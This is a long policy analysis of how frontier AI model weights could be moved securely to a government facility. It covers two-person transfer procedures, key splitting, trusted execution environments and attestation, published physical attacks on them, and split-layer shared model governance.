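*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to work out how independent evaluators can examine a model safely. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. It describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators send the model questions and see its answers. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words,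 and may be able to train it further on their own data. At the highest, they can read everything, including the weights and training data.

Even an evaluator with the highest level of access doesn't need her own copy of the weights. She can write a program that examines them, let the developer inspect it and run it where the model is hosted, and receive only the results.

Developers have reason to offer evaluators more than the lowest level of access. Hurel and colleagues cite an argument by Stephen Casper and others that evaluators who see only questions and answers may misidentify why a model behaves as it does. But deeper access creates more opportunities for theft. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks, including stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. Both are easier to fix than a stolen copy of the weights, because the developer can close an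 account.

A government facility may have needs that supervised access cannot meet. Its scientists would have to send secret questions to the company's servers, which is probably one reason Los Alamos wanted o3 on its own machine. A facility that must keep working in a crisis also can't depend on a connection to the company. But if officials only want to know whether a model is dangerous, they can send their own staff to the developer instead of moving the weights.

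### Weight enclaves and their one exit

When a copy of the weights does have to move, the first obstacle is the developer's own security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company could protect its weights from the most capable states. It is a preliminary draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach that level of protection by 2028 or 2029. The draft adds to NIST's general catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

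Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of computers, each in a single building. Only software that the company has tested and signed could run there. The company would surround the enclaves with a larger research network that has no internet connection.

Hardware would also limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief could not extract the weights in a useful time even if nobody noticed the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen the limit, which depends on the model's size. At ten kilobytes a second, for example, two terabytes would take more than six years. This method works only if the model is much larger than the answers the company needs to send out. Otherwise, the company would need other controls.

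Anything too large for the limit must leave on encrypted physical media. Someone exporting a model is therefore allowed to bypass the enclave's strongest barrier, so the company should guard the machine that writes the drives at least as closely as it guards the network.

The draft has one two-person requirement for commands and another for rooms. Under dual authorisation, a sensitive command runs only after two authorised people approve it. Each organisation chooses which commands to include, with emphasis on those that involve the weights or their keys. For an operation on the weights, at least one approver must belong to the highest of five personnel tiers. Two-person integrity, the draft's name for the two-person rule, applies to the rooms where anyone could reach protected information.

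A company needs both remote approval and in-person supervision of an export, because an approver in another building cannot see whether the engineer is writing one drive or two, and a colleague standing beside the engineer may not know what the command does.

Neither rule requires the two people to have different employers. The draft deals mainly with one organisation moving weights between its own buildings, so a company and a government would have to add that requirement to their agreement.

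### Ten stages

Suppose that a company has to send a two-terabyte model to a government facility in another city. Each institution appoints three key-holders, and decryption requires two from each. The two institutions also exchange representatives, so that each can watch the other's work. The transfer then has ten stages:

| Stage | Who acts | Who checks | Form of the weights | What a person left alone could take |
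|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and hash the file | Company engineer | Second company engineer | Plaintext | The weights |
| Encrypt | Company engineer | Second company engineer | Plaintext, then ciphertext | The weights |
| Split the key | Company engineer | Each key-holder | Ciphertext | The whole key |
| Write and seal the drive | Company engineer | Facility's representative | Ciphertext | An extra encrypted copy |
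| Log the drive | Company custodian | Facility's representative | Ciphertext | An encrypted drive left off the list |
| Send the drive and the shares | Separate couriers | Staff who receive them | Ciphertext | The encrypted drive or one share |
| Check the hash on arrival | Facility engineer | Company's representative | Ciphertext | The encrypted drive |
| Assemble the quorum | Two key-holders from each institution | The other institution's key-holders | Ciphertext | The whole key, from the machine that rebuilds it |
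| Load the model | Facility engineer | Company's representative | Plaintext | The weights |
| Retire the drive and the encrypted source copy | Engineers at both ends | The other institution's representative | Ciphertext | An encrypted copy |

The weights are in plaintext on the company's machine until the engineers have encrypted the file and erased their working copy, and again on the facility's machine from loading onwards. At either stage, one unwatched person could take a usable model. In between, a thief would need the key as well as the encrypted file.

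### Preparing the file

The company freezes the file by choosing one exact version of the model and stopping all changes to the copy it will send. An engineer then calculates the file's hash, a fingerprint that is commonly 256 bits long and changes completely if even one bit of the file differs. With a secure hash function, nobody knows a practical way to produce a different file with the same hash.

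A second engineer repeats the calculation with a different program, because two people who rely on the same screen can make the same mistake, as Bybit's approvers did. The facility's representative writes down the resulting hash. A thief can't rebuild the weights from it, but the facility can use the hash later to confirm that it has the right version. If an insider tampered with the model before the freeze, the hash wouldn't reveal the change, because the engineers would have calculated the hash from the altered file.

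Under the rules that Thiergart and colleagues propose, anyone outside the highest personnel tier, such as the representative, needs a continuous escort from that tier and a log of everything they do. She would presumably not count as one of the two authorised people, so the company would have to supply both, and at least three people would be in the room. Her presence is still worth the extra work because she is the only person there who does not work for the company.

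The engineers encrypt the file inside the enclave, so plaintext never reaches the machine that writes the drives. They split the key among the six holders as described for two institutions, then erase the complete key and the plaintext working copy. Each holder verifies their share before the drive leaves. The company's original model stays in service throughout.

An insider could most easily make a second copy while writing the drive, because a second drive would look just like the first. The engineers should therefore count the blank drives they bring in, and the representative should account for every serial number before anyone leaves. She also calculates the hash of the ciphertext, which she can do on her own equipment outside the enclave because the drive contains only encrypted data. She and an engineer then seal the drive in a numbered tamper-evident bag.

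The log records the serial number, the seal number, both hashes, and the name of each person who takes custody and when they take it. Each institution keeps its own signed copy, so neither can secretly change the record.

Filming the transfer would help settle disputes, and the operators of the internet's root key film their own procedures. But the SL5 draft bars cameras, microphones and all wireless devices from protected rooms. A company that follows it would have to make an exception or start filming after the encrypted drive has left the room. Without an exception, the written log would be the main evidence of what happened inside.

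### The journey

Two couriers, one from each institution, carry the drive to the facility. The facility's key-holders already have their shares, which reached them by another route. The company's key-holders stay behind with theirs and set out only after the facility reports that the drive has arrived with its seal intact and the correct hash.

Because the company delays its shares, it can still cancel the transfer. If the drive disappears on the road, the company's three key-holders destroy their shares. Nobody can then open the file on the drive unless the encryption itself fails. This does much the same job as the command disablement system on some nuclear warheads, but the company doesn't need to reach the drive. It does need to be sure that nobody has copied its shares or kept the original key.

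A fast thief could copy the drive and return it before the couriers are due. Tamper-evident bags make this harder to hide, and the two couriers should stay with the drive at all times, including overnight. If the seal looks wrong on arrival, the safest course is to treat the ciphertext as stolen, destroy the key shares and start again with a new key. Starting again takes a few days, but the thief can't decrypt the stolen copy because its key no longer exists.

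### Arrival and loading

At the facility, an engineer and the company's representative compare the seal and serial numbers with the log and recalculate the hash of the ciphertext. They can do this without decrypting anything, so they should finish before any of the company's key-holders arrive. The two institutions should agree in advance that either representative can stop the transfer if there is a mismatch, even though it may only mean that the drive is damaged.

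If the facility also follows the SL5 draft, it must hold data from outside in a physically separate staging area and screen it for malicious content. Screening software can't examine encrypted weights, and decrypting them in the staging area would create a third place where they exist in plaintext. The simplest solution is for the facility to accept the matching hash as proof of the file's identity and rely on tests at the developer's site, before the freeze, for evidence that the model is safe. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so skipping it sacrifices less security than it might seem to.

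Two key-holders from each institution then enter their shares into a machine with no network connection and no permanent storage. To keep anyone from copying the key, both institutions inspect the machine beforehand and watch someone switch it off afterwards. The SL5 draft would have AI chips store keys in a component that the host computer cannot read. The parties could then send the key only to a chip whose identity they have verified through attestation.

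After decryption, the engineer calculates the hash of the plaintext and the company's representative compares it with the value from the first stage. The earlier test of the ciphertext showed that nobody had changed the drive in transit. This second test would also reveal whether an engineer at the company had encrypted a different model from the one agreed on.

The plaintext weights stay at the facility for as long as it uses the model, so the facility has to run the two-person rule itself after the company's representative leaves. Keeping two people in the room around the clock, rather than only when someone has work to do there, would take 336 hours of attendance a week, or at least nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness.

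A purpose-built facility can reduce how much depends on those employees. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that only run trained models, with links that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. The buildings would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Those limits would frustrate researchers who change their software every day, but they suit a government office that receives a finished model and queries it.

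To finish, the engineers destroy the drive in front of the company's representative, the company erases its encrypted source copy, and all six key-holders destroy their shares. Destroying the shares matters most, because it also makes any encrypted copy that nobody knows about unreadable, as long as nobody kept the complete key. Proving that someone has erased plaintext is much harder. The facility doesn't need to keep the drive as a backup, because the company can repeat the transfer if the facility's machines fail.

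### A nearer target than SL5

Few companies could follow the SL5 draft today, because it requires new buildings and chips with security features that manufacturers don't yet fully provide. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets a more achievable target. It lists 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, adapted from the same NIST catalogue. The controls address 31 ways of stealing weights that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them gradually over six to twelve months.

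SL3 is the lowest level meant to stop insiders, so it is a sensible minimum for both ends of a transfer. But a company could complete 250 of the 262 controls and still lack the ones that matter when an engineer copies weights to a drive. A recipient should ask which controls are unfinished and whether they affect drives, keys or the people who handle them.

A separate RAND list of controls for model weights includes encrypting the weights and restricting access to authorised staff by role. Both are necessary, but neither specifies how many people must be present when someone reads the weights, so access lists do not replace two-person control.

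### What the laboratories say

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights, and that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. These measures are close to the dual authorisation and outbound limit in the SL5 draft, although the draft is stricter about buildings, staff and chips.

By August 2026, Anthropic had acknowledged in a risk report that its existing measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). It said it was investing in stronger safeguards and that no leading developer had reached the required level. This is compatible with the 2025 announcement, since two-party authorisation does little against collusion or a misleading request.

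Less information is available about OpenAI. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

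RAND had published its SL3 framework only three months earlier, so the assessments do not show that either company tried to follow it and failed. But if the assessments are accurate, a government that received weights from either company would be getting them from a sender with incomplete defences against insiders.

Google DeepMind's public plans were weaker in 2025. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticised the company for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 does not cover insiders, so meeting only that level would give a company no assurance against its own engineers. Nevo was criticising Google DeepMind's stated plans, and its actual security may have been better.

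The SL5 draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former Google DeepMind CISO as contributors. The acknowledgements also state that contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents, so their involvement is evidence of interest but does not show that their companies comply with the draft.

### Who verifies the claims

Nearly all of this rests on companies' own statements or on unnamed sources. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, provides for some outside scrutiny. It commits signatories to give independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources, in some cases including access to a model's internal components. But Hurel and colleagues point out that the Code does not define what "appropriate access" means in practice. An evaluator who tests whether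 a model can help with a cyberattack also learns little about who can copy its weights.

The SL5 draft has a similar gap, because a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its protected rooms. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Auditors found unlocked server racks at the NSA, which shows why the question matters.

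Other industries rely less on trust. RAND has studied how compliance regimes get nuclear, chemical and health-care organisations to adopt security standards, and what the American government and AI developers could learn from them. Anne Neuberger, a former head of intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that AI companies should "be required to do a lot more".

The recipient can verify some things without a law requiring it. Its representative sees the room, the locks and the people, and the recipient can refuse the weights if she sees that the second engineer is not paying attention. It can also ask for the results of the exfiltration tests that the NIST catalogue requires, in which a team tries to get data out of a protected system. The sender can demand the same of the facility. Both sides should insist on this before the first transfer, because each has less bargaining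 power afterwards.

### Delay and distributed training

The main objection to these controls is that they slow down AI development. Rosen said that protection against states would require companies to isolate systems, restrict employees' access and tighten control of their suppliers, which could delay new models. Nevo said that a company that spends heavily on security puts itself at a commercial disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same.

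The ban on direct network links between enclaves could especially hamper the companies that want to train a single model in several distant data centres, which must repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights. For a trillion-weight model at two bytes per correction, one full exchange is two terabytes, as large as the model. If the centres exchanged corrections every minute, they would do so 1,440 times a day, while couriers making one delivery a day would allow only one exchange.

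Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may prove infeasible under their rule. Their one alternative, which is speculative, is for separate centres to train a model by reinforcement learning (the model makes attempts and learns from their scores) and synchronise once a day using physical media. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could be made secure against states, which would allow the rule to be relaxed, and invite other ideas if not. Their answer is candid but incomplete, and a company that depends on distributed training could reasonably refuse to adopt the rule until someone has tested an alternative.

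The suggestions for working within the outbound limit are more practical. A company can move systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, send out final answers without the model's intermediate reasoning, or have the protected model write plans for experiments that less capable models carry out elsewhere.

Their broader answer to the cost is for companies to start now on whatever takes years, so that they could activate full SL5 protection within six months of deciding they need it. This spares them some of the daily inconvenience in the meantime, but they still have to pay for the buildings. It also relies on someone recognising the right moment. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology thought it likely that, without a change of course, AI research would be significantly automated before anyone reached SL5.

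Most of the objection doesn't apply to a one-off transfer, because the company sends a finished model and nobody has to exchange corrections with the facility. Suppose the engineers read or write the whole file seven times for hashing, encryption, copying and decryption. At one gigabyte a second, that takes about four hours. Scheduling the key-holders and travelling would take longer, but a few days is a small delay for a model that a facility will use for months.

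The burden grows if the facility wants every update. Ten transfers a year require ten sets of couriers and forty appearances by key-holders, and people who have done the same thing nine times without incident may start to skip steps. The parties could limit full transfers to the versions the facility needs and let the facility's staff test the others at the company.

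## Releasing the key only to approved hardware

A sender that delivers plaintext weights has to trust the recipient from then on. It can keep more control by delivering only encrypted weights and releasing the key only to a processor built to hide both the key and the weights from its operators. This is the closest digital counterpart to a permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock inside a nuclear weapon, because the recipient has the model but cannot use it until the sender releases the key.

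The processor still has to hold the model in plaintext. There are ways to compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but they are not yet ready for models of this size, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Security therefore depends on how well the processor prevents its own operator from accessing the model.

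### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary computer, the kernel (the core of the operating system) can read everything in memory, so an administrator who controls it can copy a model while it runs, even without the key that decrypts the file on disk. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware blocks the kernel from accessing. The processor encrypts the memory this area uses and disables debugging tools that could reveal what the program inside is doing. Hardware has to enforce these protections because an administrator could switch off software protections. The main commercial versions are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

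AI models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, separate chips such as those made by NVIDIA, so the protection has to cover them too. In one design, the accelerator decrypts the weights itself and the main processor only passes along ciphertext. In another, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so both chips handle plaintext and a thief needs to defeat only one of them.

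In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does not rely on the main processor. They consider it a promising alternative, but chipmakers need years to develop such features.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security analysis of NVIDIA's protection, called it a major step forward but found that it secures bulk data and does not always secure the context around that data. NVIDIA's proprietary components made the analysis harder, so a developer who relies on this protection has to trust the manufacturer's word for part of it.

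### Attestation

A remote sender needs to know that the machine requesting the key has a real TEE and is not an ordinary server imitating one. Attestation provides evidence of this through a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the hardware and the software it is running. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash, called a measurement, of each piece of software it loads, from the start-up code to the program that will run the model. Changing even one character of the program changes its measurement.

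The hardware signs the measurements with a private key, and certificates from the manufacturer let anyone confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. The system works only while the private key stays secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign a false statement that an unprotected machine is protected.

Even a truthful attestation shows only that the program is the approved one. If the approved program has a weight-export function, it can still export the weights, as Imran Siddique pointed out in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* in September 2026. Thiergart and colleagues add that current accelerators cannot prevent someone from combining permitted operations to get data out.

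Both institutions should therefore read the program's source code before they approve its measurement. They also need to confirm that the finished program matches that code, which they cannot both do if one of them built it alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that gives exactly the same result every time, so that each party can build the program separately and compare the results.

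### From challenge to renewal

A key broker is a service that releases a decryption key to machines that meet an agreed policy. The exchange has six steps:

1. The program in the TEE asks for the key, and the broker replies with a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report containing the challenge, the measurements and the temporary public key. If the policy requires it, the accelerator supplies evidence too.
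3. The broker traces the certificates back to the manufacturer, verifies the signatures and finds out whether anyone has revoked them.
4. The broker confirms that the challenge is the one it has just issued and that the policy lists the measurements as approved.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key under the temporary public key and sends it.
6. The program recovers the key with its temporary private key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

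Without the challenge, the recipient could record a valid report, change the software and present the old report. The temporary keys prevent a different attack, in which an unapproved machine forwards a report from an approved one. The unapproved machine would receive the broker's reply but could not read it, because the private key never left the approved machine.

The broker can forward the evidence to a separate attestation service instead of judging it itself, as in the design described in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. That service may consult another run by NVIDIA or Intel. When it does, the sender trusts the manufacturer both to build the chip and to vouch for it each time the key is released.

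Approved software may later prove to have a flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the old version stays on the approved list, a thief can deliberately run it and use the flaw to reach the weights. Removing that version from the list prevents further releases of the key to machines running it, but does not affect a machine that already has the key.

Permission to use the key has to expire. In the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification that Siddique's company published in September 2026, the program serving the model must renew its permission at set intervals. If it doesn't renew in time, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. It should also erase the decrypted weights, because they work without the key.

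A shorter interval gives the sender more control but makes a network failure more likely to stop the model. If permission lasts 24 hours, a withdrawal may not take effect for a day, and a network failure longer than a day will stop the model. The program also needs a clock that the recipient cannot alter, or the permission might never expire.

### Human quorums and the broker's administrator

Software decides whether to release the key each time, so people exercise control mainly through the policy it applies. The Weight Custody Manifest requires both the model's builder and the custodian, who operates the key-release service, to sign the policy. Each institution could require two of its three key-holders to agree before it signs. The key-holders would have to meet whenever the approved software changed, but not every time a machine restarted. The recipient should not be the custodian, because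 it would then operate the service that is supposed to restrain it.

A quorum can also approve individual releases of the key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when the weights need decrypting. A hardware security module could enforce the quorum.

This would work for an occasional restart, but not for daily renewals. Four key-holders would have to appear a total of 1,460 times a year, and they would probably soon stop reading what they approved. The quorum could instead authorise a month of use and let the broker handle the daily renewals during that month.

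One administrator can defeat all these arrangements if he can change the broker's policy. A thief no longer has to know the key if he can edit the policy to give himself permission to use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a company that keeps its encrypted weights and its key service in the same cloud account. Someone who takes over the administrator's account can find the weights, change the policy and decrypt the weights without using a TEE.

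In the Weight Custody Manifest, the broker keeps a record of which manifest to trust, so it rejects an outsider's policy even if the signatures are valid. But an administrator who could change that record could substitute his own policy. The quorum therefore has to control changes to the broker, including its software, its list of trusted certificates and any backup of the key.

NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* calls for a record of each release or refusal, noting the key, the request and the policy version. Sending each record to a second institution as it is made would expose a dishonest administrator who obtained the key through the broker, but only after he had it.

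Secret sharing could prevent the theft instead of recording it. The sender and an outside auditor could each run a broker that held one share of the model's key. Each broker would check the attestation independently and encrypt its share for the program in the TEE, which would need both shares to recover the key. An administrator at either institution could then leak only one share, which would be useless without the other. The complete key would exist only inside the TEE, except when the sender first created it. A forged attestation would still defeat this arrangement because both brokers would accept it.

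### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside TEEs, released a developer preview of the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest identifies a set of encrypted weights and contains the signed policy for releasing their key. Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said existing products protect the customer from the model, while this one "protects the model from the customer".

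According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. OPAQUE also says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files.

If these claims are right, the exchange works on real chips, but frontier models need more than one accelerator. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 25, with protected links between them. The AMD and Intel servers also belonged to large cloud companies that presumably were not trying to break into them, so a customer who wanted the weights would be a harder test.

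Anyone can run OPAQUE's suite of 91 tests. It has four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests, and covers the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from the original. Siddique reported that the reference software passed all 91 tests. He also ran an example in which the broker released a placeholder key to a program with an approved measurement and refused to release it to a program whose measurement was not on the list.

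The tests use made-up certificates in place of a manufacturer's, and they skip the cryptographic verification of accelerators. In the public example, the broker and the supposedly protected program run in the same ordinary process, with no TEE. Passing the tests therefore shows that the software's logic works on these inputs, but not that a real processor keeps out its operator or that a real machine erases its key. Siddique acknowledged that the example lacks hardware protection and that erasure is difficult to prove, and described the 91 tests as a self-test, not independent certification.

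Help Net Security identified a more serious limit that better tests would not remove. A broker cannot distinguish a signature made inside a genuine chip from one made with a key that a thief extracted from that chip. OPAQUE does not claim to have solved this problem and refers users to the research on physical attacks.

### Proprietary models on customers' machines

Other companies offered similar arrangements before OPAQUE published its specification. NVIDIA has a blueprint, last updated on 1 June 2026, for delivering encrypted frontier models to computers that a customer controls. The model's owner keeps control of the weights, and the customer controls the inputs, where the outputs go and what the system may log.

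NVIDIA presents the arrangement as an alternative to using a model over the internet, which requires customers to send their data to the developer, and to releasing open weights, which means the developer loses control of them. Fortanix, whose software NVIDIA uses in the blueprint, offers a service that packages the encrypted model for distribution and releases the key only after both the processor and the accelerator pass attestation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin accelerators, including a full rack of Rubin chips.

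These offers are evidence of commercial interest, but a blueprint or sales brief does not show how well the lock resists a customer determined to open it. OpenAI and Los Alamos have not said whether this kind of lock protects o3.

TEEs can also protect customers' data rather than the model. According to the AI company Cohere's *Security Model*, its Model Vault Encrypted service protects customers' prompts and responses even from the operator of the underlying infrastructure. A company with such a service has experience with TEEs, but not necessarily with a customer who is trying to steal the model.

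### Physical attacks

Researchers published three inexpensive physical attacks on TEEs in 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported the costs of the first two, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reported the cost of the third.

| Attack | What it compromised | Equipment cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Physical access to the server |
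| WireTap | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Physical access to the server |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and attestation for NVIDIA accelerators | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the kernel |

TEE.fail matters most for model weights because it affects newer processors and the accelerators that rely on them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted a signing key from an Intel processor that Intel's system still rated as fully trusted. They could then pass NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads without TEE protection. A key broker that relied on that attestation would have sent the model's key to an unprotected machine.

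The equipment needed for the attack costs under $1,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Earlier work had estimated around $170,000, which might have discouraged an amateur. The attack takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), so a brief lapse in supervision could give an attacker enough time.

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such attacks were outside the scope of its memory encryption, and it kept to that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). SecurityWeek reported that AMD also treats attacks requiring physical access as out of scope. Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

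The manufacturers' position is reasonable for the customers they had in mind. Server TEEs rely on the data centre operator for physical security, which is acceptable to a business that trusts a cloud company's guards but not to a model developer that distrusts the operator.

Some users of TEEs now release secrets only to machines in locations they trust, or only to particular processors on an approved list. A thief who extracts a key from a chip at home then cannot use it to impersonate a machine in a guarded building. These checks do not protect the sender if the building's guards work for the thief.

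### When a state owns the building

A state that receives weights on its own premises has everything it needs for the physical attacks. It can access the servers at any time, control their kernels and employ experts with far better equipment than a university laboratory has. Approving only the processors in that building would give the sender little protection, because the state can attack those processors.

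Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand attacks by states, require TEEs with protection against physical attack. But Thiergart and colleagues found that the makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Restricting the key to ordinary commercial hardware therefore does not meet the standard when the recipient is a state. If a company would refuse to give a state the plaintext weights, it should not send the encrypted weights with this restriction as the only safeguard.

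The lock is still useful against people who work for the state but lack its full cooperation. An administrator with remote access, or a foreign hacker who took over the administrator's account, could no longer simply copy the weights from memory. To steal them, an insider would usually need physical access to the hardware, which is easier to guard than every account on a network.

The sender could ask to station its own representative at the servers, paired with someone from the state. That would protect against an employee acting alone. But if the state decided to take the weights, the representative would be outnumbered, as the American officer was at a Thor site.

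A machine on a classified network may have no outside connection, in which case it cannot reach a broker at the sender's premises. Couriers could carry the challenge, the report and the encrypted key, which are all small, but daily renewal would require a daily trip. The parties could put the broker in the state's building, but then the state could attack the broker too. Or they could renew permission every three months, but then a withdrawal might take up to three months to take effect.

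The recipient may also object. A government that wants the model for emergencies has little reason to let a company, possibly a foreign one, turn it off by withholding a renewal. Pakistani officials had a similar fear about American PALs.

### Comparison with a PAL

| Point | Permissive action link | Key release to approved hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of use | Has to hold until an authorised crew unlocks the weapon | Has to protect the weights for as long as the model runs |
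| Disablement | Some weapons damage their own components | The program wipes its key when permission lapses |
| Revocation | Offers little control once the crew has the code | The sender can refuse the next renewal |
| Possession by the adversary | Designers prepared for capture | Manufacturers exclude physical attacks |

A trusted execution environment (TEE) has a harder job after the key arrives than before, whereas a permissive action link (PAL) has done its job once the weapon is unlocked. A nuclear weapon is destroyed when it is used, so nobody can steal it afterwards. But a model in continuous service for six months spends more than 4,000 hours in plaintext inside the processor, and a thief needs to succeed only once in that time.

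Disabling a model is easier to reverse than disabling a weapon. Damaging a weapon's components is costly, so its owner might hesitate to do it on suspicion alone. A model's sender can withhold permission as a precaution and restore it the same day. But wiping a key affects only a machine that carries out the instruction, and it doesn't protect weights that someone has already extracted.

Hardware-controlled release has its clearest advantage in revocation. Once a bomber crew has unlocked its weapons, the owner has to rely on other controls and on the crew's obedience. If a model depends on regular renewals, the sender can reconsider at each one, provided that the TEE is intact and the recipient has not taken the key.

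The PAL compares better when an adversary has physical possession of the device. Outside analysts expected the later PALs to withstand even an attacker with a national laboratory's skills, whereas researchers have defeated commercial TEEs with equipment costing less than $50. The evidence is uneven, because far fewer people can examine a PAL than can buy a server to attack. Still, weapon designers planned for their weapons being captured, and the SL5 draft similarly calls for chipmakers to provide accelerators that protect their memory and computing cores from tampering.

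## Running a model that no single party holds

When a sender releases a key to approved hardware, the complete model still ends up inside one machine. A stricter arrangement never assembles the weights in one place. Each party holds something the model needs to run, so all of them must take part in every use. Researchers call this aim shared model governance, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists it among the unsolved problems of AI security.

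In an ordinary transfer, the developer trained the model and keeps the original, so dividing the recipient's copy makes the recipient depend on the developer but not the other way round. The two depend on each other only if they train the model jointly from the start or the developer gives up its copy.

### Dividing the layers

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving the layers to different parties. In its example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the activations to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also measures the error and sends corrections back so that Alice can adjust her layer. Neither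 sends the other any weights, and either can stop the model by refusing to take part.

Alice holds the first layers and can read the question, while Bob holds the last layers and can read the answer, so they consent to different things. A party that cares mainly about what the model produces should ask for the last layers. Neither Alice nor Bob can approve each step by hand. A language model that writes 50 tokens a second would need 50 approvals a second from each of them, so software has to give the approvals under an agreed policy.

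Distance also slows the model, which must finish each token before it can start on the next. If a message takes 25 milliseconds each way between Alice and Bob, a single conversation can't go faster than 20 tokens a second.

### What a thief pays to replace the missing layers

Alice could keep her own layer and train replacements for Bob's. Martic and colleagues called this the problem of model completion and defined its hardness as

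hardness = expected cost of retraining the incomplete model ÷ cost of the original training,

where both costs run to the same level of performance and the attacker uses the fastest retraining method available. A hardness of 0 means that the missing part costs nothing to replace. A hardness of 1 means that the attacker might as well start again, which is always possible, so the value cannot exceed 1. Splitting a model therefore gives no protection against anyone who can afford to train one.

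The researchers assumed that the attacker had all the training data and everything else except the missing weights. They trained five systems, reset one layer of each to random values, and measured how long retraining took. Two of the systems, AlexNet and ResNet50, sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into categories. The other three are A3C and Rainbow, which learn to play Atari games, and IMPALA, which learns tasks in a set of three-dimensional game levels.

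They tried retraining the whole network, and training only the new layer while freezing the surviving ones. On A3C, they also tried a larger replacement layer and different random starting values, but neither helped. The table gives the range of the median amount of training needed across the layers they tested, using whichever procedure needed less for each layer.

| System | Cost of full recovery | Cost of recovering half the original improvement |
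|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44% | 6–18% |
| ResNet50 | 34–36% | 2–9% |
| A3C | 11–66% | 6–42% |
| Rainbow, with the old agent's recorded games | 39–52% | 25–34% |
| Rainbow, without them | 70–71% | 49–58% |
| IMPALA | 39–51% | 28–62% |

The number of missing weights had little effect on how much training it took to replace them. Replacing an AlexNet layer of 34,944 weights took about as much training as replacing one of 16.8 million. In A3C, replacing the first layer, which had less than 1 per cent of the weights, took 66 per cent of the original training, while replacing a later layer that had 93 per cent of the weights took only 33 per cent. Two institutions that split a model's weights equally may therefore have very unequal control over it.

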